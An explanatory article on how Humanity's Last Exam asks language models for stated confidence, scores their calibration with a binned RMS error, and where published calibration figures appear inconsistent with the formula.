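# Calibration of model confidence on Humanity's Last Exam

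## The exam and what it means for a model to be calibrated

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a test for large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It contains 2,500 public questions, most of them at the level of a graduate student or a specialist. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI systems, created the test and released it in January 2025. For each question, a model has to give an answer and a number from 0% to 100% for the chance that the answer is right. Researchers use the results to measure both how much the model can solve and its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right.

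At launch, every model the exam's makers tested got more than 90% of the questions wrong, usually while reporting close to 100% confidence in its wrong answers. The reported gap between confidence and accuracy has since shrunk considerably, but it can shrink without a model getting any better at telling when it is wrong.

### Where the exam came from

By late 2024, the strongest models could no longer be told apart by their scores on standard tests. The leading models answered more than 90% of questions correctly on Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), one of the most popular tests, which has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects. That left almost no room for a better model to score higher. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave this as their reason for building a much harder test.

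The two organisations gathered questions from experts through the autumn of 2024, according to Scale AI's announcement of the results. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. The organisations offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship of the paper to anyone whose question was accepted. They accepted only questions that leading models of the time had failed, which matters a great deal for interpreting the calibration figures.

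The first public version, released on 23 January 2025, had 3,000 questions. The makers then paid outsiders to report mistakes until 21 March, and removed the confirmed errors. They also removed questions that a model could answer with a simple web search, and replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve pool. On 3 April 2025 they fixed the set at 2,500. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the company's public leaderboard page, reports that models perform similarly on the final set and the earlier one, though a figure from the January paper can differ by several points from a later figure for the same model.

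*Nature* published the peer-reviewed version on 28 January 2026. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) gave it a new title, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, and described the test more modestly than the preprint did. The preprint introduced it as "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The *Nature* abstract replaces "final" with "expert-level", and the article uses the test's full name only briefly before switching to the initials.

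The Center for AI Safety maintains a corrected and updated version of the exam called HLE-Rolling. Its 17 September 2026 release also replaces some easy questions with harder ones that the exam's makers had kept private. HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, followed five days later. Scale's leaderboard still reports results on the fixed set of 2,500 questions.

### What the questions look like

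HLE's questions are spread very unevenly across more than a hundred subjects. Mathematics makes up 41% of them, biology and medicine 11%, computer science and AI 10%, physics 9%, the humanities and social sciences 9%, chemistry 7%, engineering 4%, and other subjects 9%. An overall calibration figure for HLE therefore largely reflects calibration on mathematics questions.

About 14% of the questions require the model to understand an image. About 24% are multiple choice, with five or more options. For the rest, the model must supply the answer itself, typically a number, a name or a short expression. The makers excluded open-ended questions and matters of opinion, and they required short, unambiguous answers so that a second language model can check each response against the answer key.

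The format also determines how confident a calibrated model should be when it guesses blindly. Its confidence should be 20% on a question with five options and close to zero on a question with no options. A model that guessed blindly on every question could expect to get just under 5% of the exam right.

One sample question is about a small paired bone that hummingbirds, alone in their order of birds, have in the sheet of tendon where a tail muscle attaches. The model has to say how many paired tendons the bone supports. Another question asks for a translation of a Palmyrene inscription from a Roman tombstone. A third asks for a list of the closed syllables in a verse of the Psalms, based on recent research into how medieval readers pronounced biblical Hebrew. Very few people could answer all three, and not many more could quickly tell whether an answer was right.

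High accuracy on questions like these would mean expert-level performance on problems with known answers. The exam's makers say it would not, on its own, show that a model can do research.

### Confidence, calibration and overconfidence

A model's stated confidence is the probability it gives, alongside its answer, that the answer is correct. Its accuracy is the share of its answers that match the answer key. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy at each confidence level. For example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct.

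Take an invented model that answers 100 questions and uses only three levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 10 | 30 | 25% | 70 points |
| 60% | 40 | 8 | 32 | 20% | 40 points |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 16 | 20% | none |
| All answers (average 66%) | 100 | 22 | 78 | 22% | 44 points |

This model is overconfident, meaning that its average stated confidence (66%) is higher than its accuracy (22%). To be calibrated, it would have needed 38 right answers in the top row and 24 in the row below.

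In the bottom group, the model answered 20 questions at 20% confidence and got 16 wrong. Its accuracy there is poor, but its calibration is perfect, because answers at 20% confidence should be wrong four times out of five. Readers could tell from the low confidence that those answers were probably wrong. The model also gave 40 answers at 95% confidence and got 30 wrong, when a calibrated model would have made about two mistakes. An accuracy score counts a wrong answer the same at 20% confidence as at 95%, while a measure of calibration takes the confidence into account.

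The exam can reveal miscalibration only over groups of answers. A single wrong answer at 95% confidence doesn't show that a model is miscalibrated, since a perfectly calibrated model gets one in twenty such answers wrong on average. Thirty wrong answers out of forty at that confidence are too many to explain by bad luck.

Under the *Nature* article's definition, a well-calibrated model is right on half of the questions where it states 50% confidence. HLE's error measure follows this definition by comparing confidence with accuracy within groups of answers. Scale Labs use a looser definition, in which a model's average confidence is similar to its accuracy on the whole benchmark. A well-calibrated model meets this condition, but a badly calibrated one can too. Suppose a model gives half of its answers at 90% confidence and the other half at 10%, and gets exactly half of each group right. Its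 average confidence and its accuracy are both 50%, but it is 40 points overconfident on one half of the exam and 40 points underconfident on the other.

Calibration, even in the stricter sense, does not guarantee that a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the invented model in the table had written 22% beside every answer, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but a reader could not have told which 22 answers to believe. The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones is called discrimination, and a model can have calibration or discrimination without the other.

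### Why the makers measured confidence

Phan and colleagues acknowledged that low accuracy on HLE was partly a result of its design, since they chose questions that models fail. They also warned that small differences in accuracy near zero are weak evidence of progress. They argued that models scoring this low should recognise their uncertainty, and that evaluators should look for confident wrong answers. This is a reasonable demand even though models can't be blamed for lacking such specialised knowledge, because a model that fails nearly every question can still be perfectly calibrated if it reports low confidence.

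Calibration matters most to people who cannot check an answer themselves. Someone who needs the hummingbird fact for a museum label might get the wrong number from a model. If the model gives 20% confidence, the sensible next step is to find an anatomist, but at 95% the wrong number probably goes on the label. The person has no other evidence, because anyone able to judge the answer would hardly have needed to ask. Expertise helps less than one might hope. HLE's reviewers held graduate degrees in their fields, but its makers did not expect them to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

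Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, make the same point about language models in general. Users increasingly trust what models write, so the lack of a reliable sign that an answer is likely to be wrong poses a substantial risk. They trace part of the problem to training and testing that reward a model for always answering, even when it lacks the knowledge.

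*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* points out that HLE's main score gives no credit for "I don't know". A model with a 3% chance of answering a question correctly can expect 0.03 points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance, so a developer who cares about the score has reason to prefer the guess. The leaderboard ranks models by accuracy, although Scale Labs stresses that it considers calibration error an important metric. The confidence figure is the only place where a model can express doubt without lowering its accuracy.

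The exam's makers have changed their wording on how much a bad calibration result proves. In the January 2025 preprint, Phan and colleagues called the high errors "indicative of hallucination", meaning that models make things up and present them as fact. Scale Labs went further and wrote of "strong evidence" for it in every model they had measured. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* objects that calibration error measures only how poorly a model estimates its own accuracy after it has answered. A model can invent answers and still have a calibration error of zero, if it gives each one 3% confidence and 3% of them are right.

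The objection seems correct, and the *Nature* article no longer describes the errors as a sign of hallucination. It still says, as the preprint did, that models frequently give wrong answers with high confidence, "failing to recognize when questions exceed their capabilities". The models did report high confidence in wrong answers, but the quoted phrase is an explanation of why they did so, which the confidence figures alone cannot establish.

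## How a model's confidence is asked for and recorded

All of HLE's confidence figures come from one line of text at the end of each response. Every model receives the same short instruction with each question, and a second language model, the judge, then converts the response into data.

### One question from prompt to record

The UK government's software for running HLE comes with an example question from set theory. In it, for each whole number n, AC(n) is the statement that, given any collection of sets with exactly n elements each, we can choose one element from every set at once. The model has to give the largest n for which AC(2) implies AC(n), without assuming the general axiom of choice.

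Along with the question, the model receives a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. It sets a three-line format: an explanation, the chosen answer, and "your confidence score between 0% and 100% for your answer". For models that don't accept system prompts, the same words go in the user's message. The instruction doesn't define what a confidence of, say, 70% should mean, give the model an option to decline, or indicate that the number will be scored.

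Suppose the model writes a paragraph of reasoning, answers 6 and gives 85% confidence. The judge model then receives the question, the whole response and the correct answer. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* uses OpenAI's o3-mini, in the version of 31 January 2025, as the judge. Structured decoding, which forces a model's output into fixed fields, makes the judge return four things: the answer it found in the response (6), its reasoning about whether that answer matches the correct one, a yes or no, and the confidence (85). The correct answer is not 6, so the judge returns "no". The calibration score uses only that "no" and the 85% confidence.

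Under its instructions, the judge only compares the model's answer with the answer key. It may not solve the problem or argue for a different answer, so any error in the key carries over into the calibration data. It should accept an answer that matches the key, or a number within a small margin of the key's, and reject anything ambiguous or inconsistent.

Checking an answer against the key can take some mathematics. In an example from Phan and colleagues, the key contains a fraction built from cosines and the model's answer is a ratio of cotangents. The judge uses a half-angle identity to show that they are equal. A program that compared them character by character would have marked the answer wrong, and any high confidence in it would have looked like overconfidence. Scale Labs warn that a different judge or judge prompt can change the verdict in borderline cases, such as rounded answers,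 and they ask other evaluators to publish the judge and prompt they use.

Phan and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 0 wherever they could. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini could run only at 1.0, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was run at 0.7. The models had no tools, such as a calculator or code execution. Two of the models in the preprint, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, could not process images and took only the text questions, about 86% of the exam. This probably makes little difference to the calibration results, because the six models scored on both the text questions and the full exam had calibration errors within two points of each other on the two sets.

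The wording of the request is a bigger worry. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure a model's uncertainty, reports that the calibration of stated confidence depends on both the format and the wording of the prompt. When Scale AI's researchers slightly changed the prompt on a test easier than HLE, the calibration error of one model, o3, fell sharply. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most tests nevertheless use a single template, on the assumption that another phrasing would give the same result. HLE also uses a single template, so its calibration scores describe a model's behaviour under one prompt.

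### When a response contains no confidence

The judge's instructions end with "Put 100 if there is no confidence score available," so the judge records a response that omits the number as 100% confident.

If 5% of a model's 2,500 responses lacked a confidence score and all 125 were wrong, HLE would record 125 fully confident errors, although the model never expressed any confidence in those answers. Average confidence would change less. A model that averaged 40% on its other answers would rise only to 43%.

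The effect on the calibration error can be much larger, because HLE's measure squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them. If the 125 blanks form their own group, with a gap of 100 points, and the other answers have a calibration error of *e* (as a fraction), the overall error is √(0.95 × *e*² + 0.05 × 1²). The table compares this with two less severe rules.

| Blanks left out | Blanks recorded as 50% | Blanks recorded as 100% |
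|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11% | 22% |
| 30% | 31% | 37% |
| 80% | 79% | 81% |

Omitting some confidence numbers would add almost nothing to the measured error of a model that is already very overconfident, but it could give a perfectly calibrated model an error of 22%. The real effect would depend on how the calculation groups the answers. The rule can't have contributed much to the very high errors of early 2025, but it could matter more for newer models with lower errors.

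Nobody seems to have published how often the rule for missing confidences applies. The *Nature* article and the leaderboard both give calibration errors without a count of missing confidences, so it is impossible to tell how much the rule affects any model's score.

On other tests, confidence numbers are sometimes missing from many responses. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), 27% of requests for a confidence from 0 to 100 produced no usable number. The paper used a simple program that looked for a whole number near the start of the reply. HLE's judge reads the entire response and would probably miss fewer. *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (2025) used a language model to help find the numbers and still reports missing numbers for 30 models. It excluded four models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, that left out the confidence on more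 than half of the questions.

Other papers treat missing confidence values less harshly. The software in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) records the confidence as unavailable. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) prompts the model again for the missing number. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* drops missing values in one analysis and replaces them with 50 in another.

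HLE's rule of recording a missing confidence as 100% removes an incentive for developers to train a model to omit its confidence on hard questions. If the makers excluded answers with no stated confidence instead, such training could lower the model's calibration error. Under the rule, a wrong answer with no stated confidence receives the largest possible penalty.

The rule treats a refusal the same way. Suppose a model responds to the set theory question with only "I don't know". The judge should record "None" as the answer, mark it wrong and enter a confidence of 100%, which counts as the greatest possible overconfidence. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), models that say they don't know, or refuse to answer, almost always put their confidence near zero when they do give a number. For these responses, 0% would be a far better guess than 100%.

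### Where the method came from, and the alternative it left out

HLE's makers followed SimpleQA in asking models to state their confidence as a percentage. SimpleQA is an OpenAI test of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used it in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* to compare two ways of measuring a model's confidence.

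In the first method, researchers asked each model for its best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. They then sorted the answers into 15 equal ranges of confidence and checked how many in each range were right. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy, but all the models tested this way were consistently overconfident. The larger models did better than their smaller versions.

The second method infers confidence from how consistently a model gives the same answer, without asking it to state a confidence. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times at temperature 1, so that the answers could vary, and counted how often the most common answer came up. If a model names Michio Sugeno in 62 of 100 attempts at the award question, its confidence in that answer is 62%. Accuracy rose with frequency in every model, and for OpenAI's o1-preview the two were roughly equal.

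Repeated sampling has a weakness, since a model with a firm misconception will give the same wrong answer every time. Still, it was better calibrated than stated confidence on SimpleQA. Scale AI researchers Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) acknowledged this in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, but called repeated sampling "prohibitively expensive" for hard reasoning questions because it takes 100 times the computing power. On HLE, it would require 250,000 responses per model instead of 2,500, many of them with long chains of reasoning.

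Besides the cost, it is hard to tell when repeated attempts at an HLE question agree. Wei and colleagues counted two answers as the same if the text matched, which works well enough for names and dates. But about three-quarters of HLE's questions aren't multiple choice, and the answer may be a formula that one attempt writes with cosines and another with cotangents. Someone would have to run a judge over the attempts to count how many gave the same answer.

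Taking fewer samples would cost less but measure confidence more coarsely. With five attempts per question, the most common answer can only have a frequency of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. Five attempts would still cost five times as much as asking the model to state its confidence as a number, which takes a single run and works on any model that can follow the instruction.

HLE borrows from SimpleQA but grades responses differently. In SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues mark a response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so "I don't know" has its own category, while HLE's judge can only return yes or no.

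### What the stated number measures

A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. It writes its confidence, such as "85%", in the same way, after the explanation and the answer. The procedure does not connect this number to the probabilities the model computed when it wrote the answer.

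A researcher with access to a model's internal probabilities can check whether they agree with the confidence it states. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared each model's stated confidence with the probability it had assigned to the option it chose, for 30 openly available models on eight tasks with a fixed set of options. Across individual questions, the average correlation was only 0.135, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship and 0 would mean none.

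Part of the explanation is that many models give nearly the same high number every time, so the number barely reflects differences between questions. The problem was worse in models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, whose stated confidence was on average further from their actual accuracy than that of the untuned versions. Zhang and colleagues call stated confidence a "lossy channel", meaning that it carries some of the internal signal but loses much of it.

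*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) suggests that a model's stated confidence reflects how ready it is to stand by its answer. In the paper's experiments, a model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later, it saw its answer again and had to choose between giving it to a user and replying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that choice considerably better than it predicted whether the answer was right.

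Kumaran also used a score called AUROC to measure how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On multiple-choice questions, the internal probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80, and the stated percentages between 0.51 and 0.68. In one test, one model gave a confidence of 100 on more than 98% of the questions.

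Stated confidence seems to contain more than a noisy estimate of correctness. If it were only that, and the model withheld an answer whenever the estimate was low, confidence would still predict the decision to answer better than it predicted correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the model's internal probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision but was close to useless for predicting whether the answer was right. Stated confidence also predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in four reasoning models, on four tests that included HLE. This is the most direct evidence on what HLE's confidence figures contain, although Kumaran asked for the confidence in a separate step after the answer, and HLE asks for both at once.

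*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) examined the internal activity of Gemma, a Google model, at the line break just after its answer, before it had written any confidence. That activity helped predict the confidence the model would state, and explained 38% of the variation beyond what the answer's token probabilities could explain. So the model seems to form some assessment around the time it answers, and this assessment is more than a copy of those probabilities.

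Models can also contain better information about whether their answers are right than they report. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes small models that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. Simple classifiers trained on the internal activity of such models can separate right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC scores of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where the stated number does little better than chance. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that training can make models report more of this information. After training, the model stated low confidence for most of its errors, and its reasoning was no less accurate.

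Internal probabilities are not an obvious replacement for stated confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier studies with conflicting results on which is more reliable, and shows that the result can depend on how researchers set up the comparison, even when the answers are identical. Developers of closed models often don't release the probabilities. Even with full access, it is hard to decide which probability to use when a model has reasoned for several pages and could write its answer in many equivalent ways.

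The stated percentage is useful because it is what a user would see. It is weaker evidence about the information available to the model, because that information may cast doubt on an answer even when the model outputs 95%.

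## How the calibration error is calculated

The root mean square (RMS) calibration error is a single percentage calculated from a model's 2,500 stated confidences and the judge's verdicts on its answers. Some features of that percentage come from the arithmetic and would appear regardless of how well the confidences distinguished right answers from wrong ones. For at least three models, the published figures don't fit the formula.

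### From 2,500 answers to one number

Since miscalibration shows only over groups of answers, the calculation puts answers with similar confidence into groups, called bins. It works as follows:

1. Sort the answers from the lowest confidence to the highest.
2. Cut the sorted list into bins with the same number of answers in each.
3. In each bin, subtract the accuracy from the average confidence. The result is the bin's gap.
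4. Square each gap and multiply it by the bin's share of all the answers.
5. Add up the results and take the square root.

As a formula:

RMS calibration error = √( Σ (n_b / N) × (conf_b − acc_b)² )

Here N is the total number of answers, n_b is the number of answers in bin b, conf_b is their average stated confidence, acc_b is the share of them that are right, and Σ means a sum over all bins.

Suppose a model gives 200 answers, sorted by confidence into two bins of 100. The less confident bin averages 60% confidence and 10% accuracy, and the more confident bin averages 95% confidence and 20% accuracy.

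| Bin | Share of answers | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap squared | Share × gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less confident | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.1250 |
| More confident | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.2813 |
| Sum | 1 | | | | | 0.4063 |

The square root of 0.4063 is 0.637, so the model's calibration error is about 64%.

Phan and colleagues credit their implementation to *PixMix* by Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021). Dan Hendrycks is also a senior author of HLE. *PixMix* describes a method of training image classifiers on photographs mixed with fractals and other strange pictures. A classifier's confidence is the probability it computes for the category it chooses, so measuring its calibration requires no prompt or judge. On distorted photographs from CIFAR-100, a standard image set, the RMS calibration error was 31.2% with ordinary training and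 8.1% with PixMix. The errors in HLE's first results ranged from 73% to 89%.

Hendrycks and colleagues took the measure from *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which had a similar motivation to HLE. Earlier work had tested calibration on inputs that resembled a model's training data. The 2018 paper argued that deployed systems also receive unfamiliar inputs and should have low confidence on them.

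*PixMix* specifies "adaptive binning", in which the boundaries between bins depend on the data, but doesn't give a bin size in its description of the measure. *AugMix* (2019), an earlier paper on image classifiers, gives the full formula and uses bins of 100 predictions. The software library pytorch-ood also uses bins of 100 by default in its version of the function (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*), which it credits to one of Hendrycks's public code collections. With that setting, HLE's 2,500 answers make 25 bins. Any remainder goes into the last bin, so a model that answers only the 2,150 or so text questions gets 20 bins of 100 and one of about 150.

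### Why the bins hold equal numbers of answers

Many calibration studies divide the confidence scale into ranges of equal width, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, regardless of how many answers fall in each. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes HLE's measure this way, with 20 ranges, but the paper HLE cites uses adaptive binning.

Bins of equal width work badly for a model that is nearly always confident, because most of its answers fall into the top one or two bins and the others may hold too few answers to measure accuracy reliably. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses bins with equal numbers of answers for this reason. It sets the number of bins with Sturges' rule, a formula based on sample size, which gives 11 bins for its 1,000 questions. The same rule would give 13 bins for HLE, each with about 190 answers.

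Equal counts also have some experimental support. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) used different versions of the calibration error to rank methods for correcting a model's confidence on five sets of images. The choice of version changed the rankings drastically. Adaptive bins, which hold equal numbers of predictions, gave more stable rankings when the number of bins changed, and the paper recommends them.

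Their drawback is that a single bin can combine quite different levels of confidence. For example, a bin might contain 50 answers at 30% confidence, of which 25 are right, and 50 at 50% confidence, of which 15 are right. The model is 20 points underconfident on the first half and 20 points overconfident on the second. But the bin as a whole has 40% confidence and 40% accuracy, so its gap is zero. A bin can only cover such different confidence levels where answers are spread thinly along the confidence scale.

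The opposite problem arises when many answers have the same confidence. If a model gives 1,000 answers at exactly 95%, the calculation has to split them into ten bins, but their confidence doesn't determine which answer goes in which bin. The accuracy of those ten bins will differ by chance.

### Squared gaps and absolute gaps

Research on calibration more often uses the expected calibration error, which takes the same gaps but averages their absolute values instead of their squares. The *Calibration Error* page in the documentation of TorchMetrics, another software library, gives both formulas and a third measure that takes only the largest gap. Pytorch-ood's version of the code has a setting that switches between the three.

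In the example of 200 answers, the expected calibration error is the average of 50 and 75, or 62.5%, and the RMS error is 63.7%. The two are close because the gaps are similar in size. Squaring raises the RMS error well above the expected calibration error when a few answers are much worse calibrated than the rest. If 5% of a model's answers are recorded as wrong with 100% confidence and the rest are perfectly calibrated, its RMS error can be 22%, while its expected calibration error is only 5%.

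When both use the same bins, the RMS error is always at least as large as the expected calibration error. An HLE calibration error therefore isn't comparable with an expected calibration error from another paper, even if both are labeled "calibration error". A model with an RMS error of 22% and a model with an expected calibration error of 5% could be equally well calibrated.

One reason to prefer squaring is that *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* found that it made different versions of the measure agree better on which methods were best. Another is that, as *AugMix* points out, the squared RMS error is one of two parts that add up to the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome. A user would also probably mind a few wildly overconfident answers more than many slightly overconfident ones, although how much more is a matter of judgement.

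Both measures ignore the direction of the error, so a model that is 30 points too confident gets the same score as one that is 30 points too cautious. Almost all the early HLE errors were overconfidence, but models can be underconfident on easier questions. When Han and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3 on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems, it got 96.7% right with an average confidence of 84%, and its calibration error was 24%.

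### What a given score can mean

That o3 result also shows that the calibration error can be larger than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, which was about 13 points. It can't be smaller. Squaring the RMS error splits it exactly into two parts:

(RMS error)² = (average confidence − accuracy)² + variance of the gaps between bins

The variance measures how much the gaps differ from one another, and it is never negative. In the worked example, average confidence is 77.5% and accuracy is 15%, a difference of 62.5 points. The two gaps, 50 and 75 points, each differ from 62.5 by 12.5 points. The error is therefore √(62.5² + 12.5²), which is again 63.7%. If both gaps had been 62.5 points, the error would have been 62.5%.

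The calibration error is at least the difference between average confidence and accuracy, however the answers are divided into bins, as long as the calculation includes every answer. This holds for bins of 100 answers, bins of 50 and 20 equal confidence ranges. With a single bin, the error equals that difference.

A model that always states 100% confidence has a calibration error of about 100% minus its accuracy, because the gap in every bin is the amount by which accuracy falls short of 100%. On HLE, such a model with 8% accuracy would have a calibration error of about 92%. OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini came close to this behaviour on GSM8K, where both had an average confidence of 100% after rounding, accuracy of about 96% and a calibration error of 4%. This low error is not evidence that they can judge their own answers, because the problems were easy enough that always stating 100% would produce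 a similar result.

The same thing happens more generally when confidence hardly varies. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) calculated the expected calibration error of a language model whose confidence averaged 98%. It did so in six ways, with different kinds and numbers of bins, and got 61.0% every time. In such a case the calibration error adds little to the accuracy score, because each extra point of accuracy lowers the error by about a point.

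A model that gets 20% of the questions right and gives 20% confidence for every answer has a calibration error close to zero, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* uses this case to argue that calibration alone is not an adequate test of confidence. It also points out that calibration depends on both the model and the set of questions. If the same model gave 20% confidence for every answer on a set where it got nothing right, its error would be 20%. On GSM8K, with 96% accuracy, its error would be 76%.

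With 20 equal ranges, the model that always writes "20%" would score exactly zero, because all its answers would land in one bin. With bins of 100 answers, it would score about 4% because of chance. Even if each answer has a 20% chance of being right, a bin might contain 16 or 25 right answers instead of exactly 20, which produces a gap. Squaring the gaps keeps those above and below zero from cancelling.

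Even a calibrated model will show some calibration error by chance. If its answers all have the same probability *p* of being right and each bin holds *m* answers, the usual formula for sampling error gives an RMS error of about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*).

| Chance of being right | Bins of 50 | Bins of 100 | Bins of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| 20% | 5.7% | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 7.1% | 5.0% | 2.2% |

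With bins of 100 answers and accuracy between 10% and 50%, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically have a calibration error of 3% to 5% on HLE. A model that gave a range of confidences could have a slightly lower error than one that always gave the same confidence, because outcomes vary less when answers are very likely or very unlikely to be right.

The measured error is the square root of the sum of the squares of the true error and the random noise, so noise matters mostly when the true error is small. Four percentage points of noise raise a true error of 5% to a measured error of about 6.4%, but raise 80% to only 80.1%. Noise therefore can't account for any noticeable part of the very high errors of early 2025.

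*Calibration in One Go* (2026) reports how much the number of bins can affect low error scores. It recalculates the RMS error of the same image classifiers with 10, 15, 100 and 500 bins. On photographs of house numbers, the error of a classifier with ordinary training rose from 5.0% with 10 bins to 8.9% with 500. The error of one trained with a version of the paper's new method almost tripled, from 2.0% to 5.6%. Using more bins leaves fewer pictures in each, which adds noise, but smaller bins can also reveal real errors that larger ones average away.

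Changing the bins can reverse which of two models appears better calibrated. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) found such reversals among neural networks when comparing results from 5 bins with results from 2,000. HLE's evaluators can avoid this particular problem by using the same bin size for every model, but it remains for anyone who recalculates one model's error with a different bin size and compares the result with the leaderboard.

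### The error reported for o1 is too low

The minimum lets readers check some published results without the individual answers. In April 2025, Han and colleagues published the average confidence, accuracy and calibration error of four OpenAI models on HLE. For o1, the average confidence was 93% and the accuracy was 8.0%, so the calibration error had to be at least 85%, but they reported 83%.

Rounding doesn't explain the difference. The average confidence could have been as low as 92.5% and the accuracy as high as 8.05%, but the error would still have to be at least 84.4%, which doesn't round to 83%.

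Two of the other three models have the same problem. The last column of the table below gives the result if every bin had the same gap and the calculation left out the highest-confidence bin.

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Minimum error | Reported error | Without the top bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 93% | 8.0% | 85.0% | 83% | 83.3% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | 96% | 13.4% | 82.6% | 80% | 79.7% |
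| o4-mini | 77% | 18.1% | 58.9% | 57% | 57.7% |
| o3 | 55% | 20.3% | 34.7% | 34% | 34.0% |

The figure for o3 is also below the minimum, but by so little that rounding could be responsible.

One reason to suspect the top bin in particular is that pytorch-ood's version of Hendrycks's function skips it. The code sorts the answers from low confidence to high and divides them into bins, but then loops over one fewer bin than it created, so it never reaches the most confident answers. Because the weights still divide by the total number of answers, the function treats the most confident 100 answers as if they had no gap.

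On a small test, this would make the result badly wrong. In the example of 200 answers, the code would count only the less confident half and return 35% instead of 64%. With 100 to 199 answers there is only one bin, so the code would return zero for any model. The effect on HLE is much smaller. Leaving out one of 25 equal bins multiplies the error by √0.96, or about 0.98, if the gap is the same in every bin. For o3-mini, the last bin also includes the remainder, so it holds about 7% of the answers and the factor is about 0.96. This would explain why o3-mini's error falls further below its minimum than o1's does.

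At least one copy of the function does not have this fault. *AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025), which tests whether models stand by true statements when a user contradicts them, includes its code in full. Its function, calib_err, uses bins of 50 by default, and its loop includes the last bin, which holds the most confident answers.

A missing top bin is a good explanation of the HLE figures for o1 and o3-mini, but the figures alone can't prove it. This explanation fits the o3 result less well than the table suggests. The table's last column assumes an equal gap in every bin, which would mean that o3's accuracy rose point for point with its confidence. But Han and colleagues describe o3's confidence as spread almost evenly from 0% to 100%, with no strong visible relationship to accuracy. If that description were exactly right, the variance between bins would raise the error to about 45%,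 and dropping the top bin would lower it only to about 42%.

The same difficulty appears in their comparison with confidences drawn at random from 0 to 100. For o1's answers, a complete sum should give about 51%, and a sum without the top 100 answers about 48%, but they reported 45%. Something else may also have affected these calculations, such as a difference in which answers went into each average.

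Some numbers may also have been copied incorrectly. For a second run on GSM8K, the post gives o1 an accuracy of 93.3%, an average confidence of 100% and a calibration error of 4%, when the calibration error should be about 7%. Han and colleagues write that the changed prompt in that run didn't affect accuracy, which had been 96.4%, so 93.3% is probably a typing error. Separate copying mistakes seem less likely for o1, o3-mini and o4-mini on HLE, because all three calibration errors are too low by roughly the amount that a missing bin would produce.

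If the top bin is missing, the effect on the early results is minor. With an error of 83% instead of 85%, o1 would still be poorly calibrated. The omission could matter much more for a model with a low error, especially because answers with no stated confidence count as 100% and so fall in the top bin.

The otherwise perfectly calibrated model omits its confidence on 125 questions and gets them all wrong. If it never states 100% itself, then with bins of 100, the top bin contains 100 of those answers and the next bin contains the other 25. The error is about 21%, before any noise, when every bin is included. Leaving out the top bin reduces it to 5%, which removes most of the penalty for omitting the confidence.

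## What models scored from early 2025 to December 2026

When HLE launched in January 2025, the best model its makers tested got less than 9% of the questions right. By late 2026, the best model got 61%. Calibration errors fell from 73–89% at launch to about 50% for a typical new model, but much less steadily than accuracy rose.

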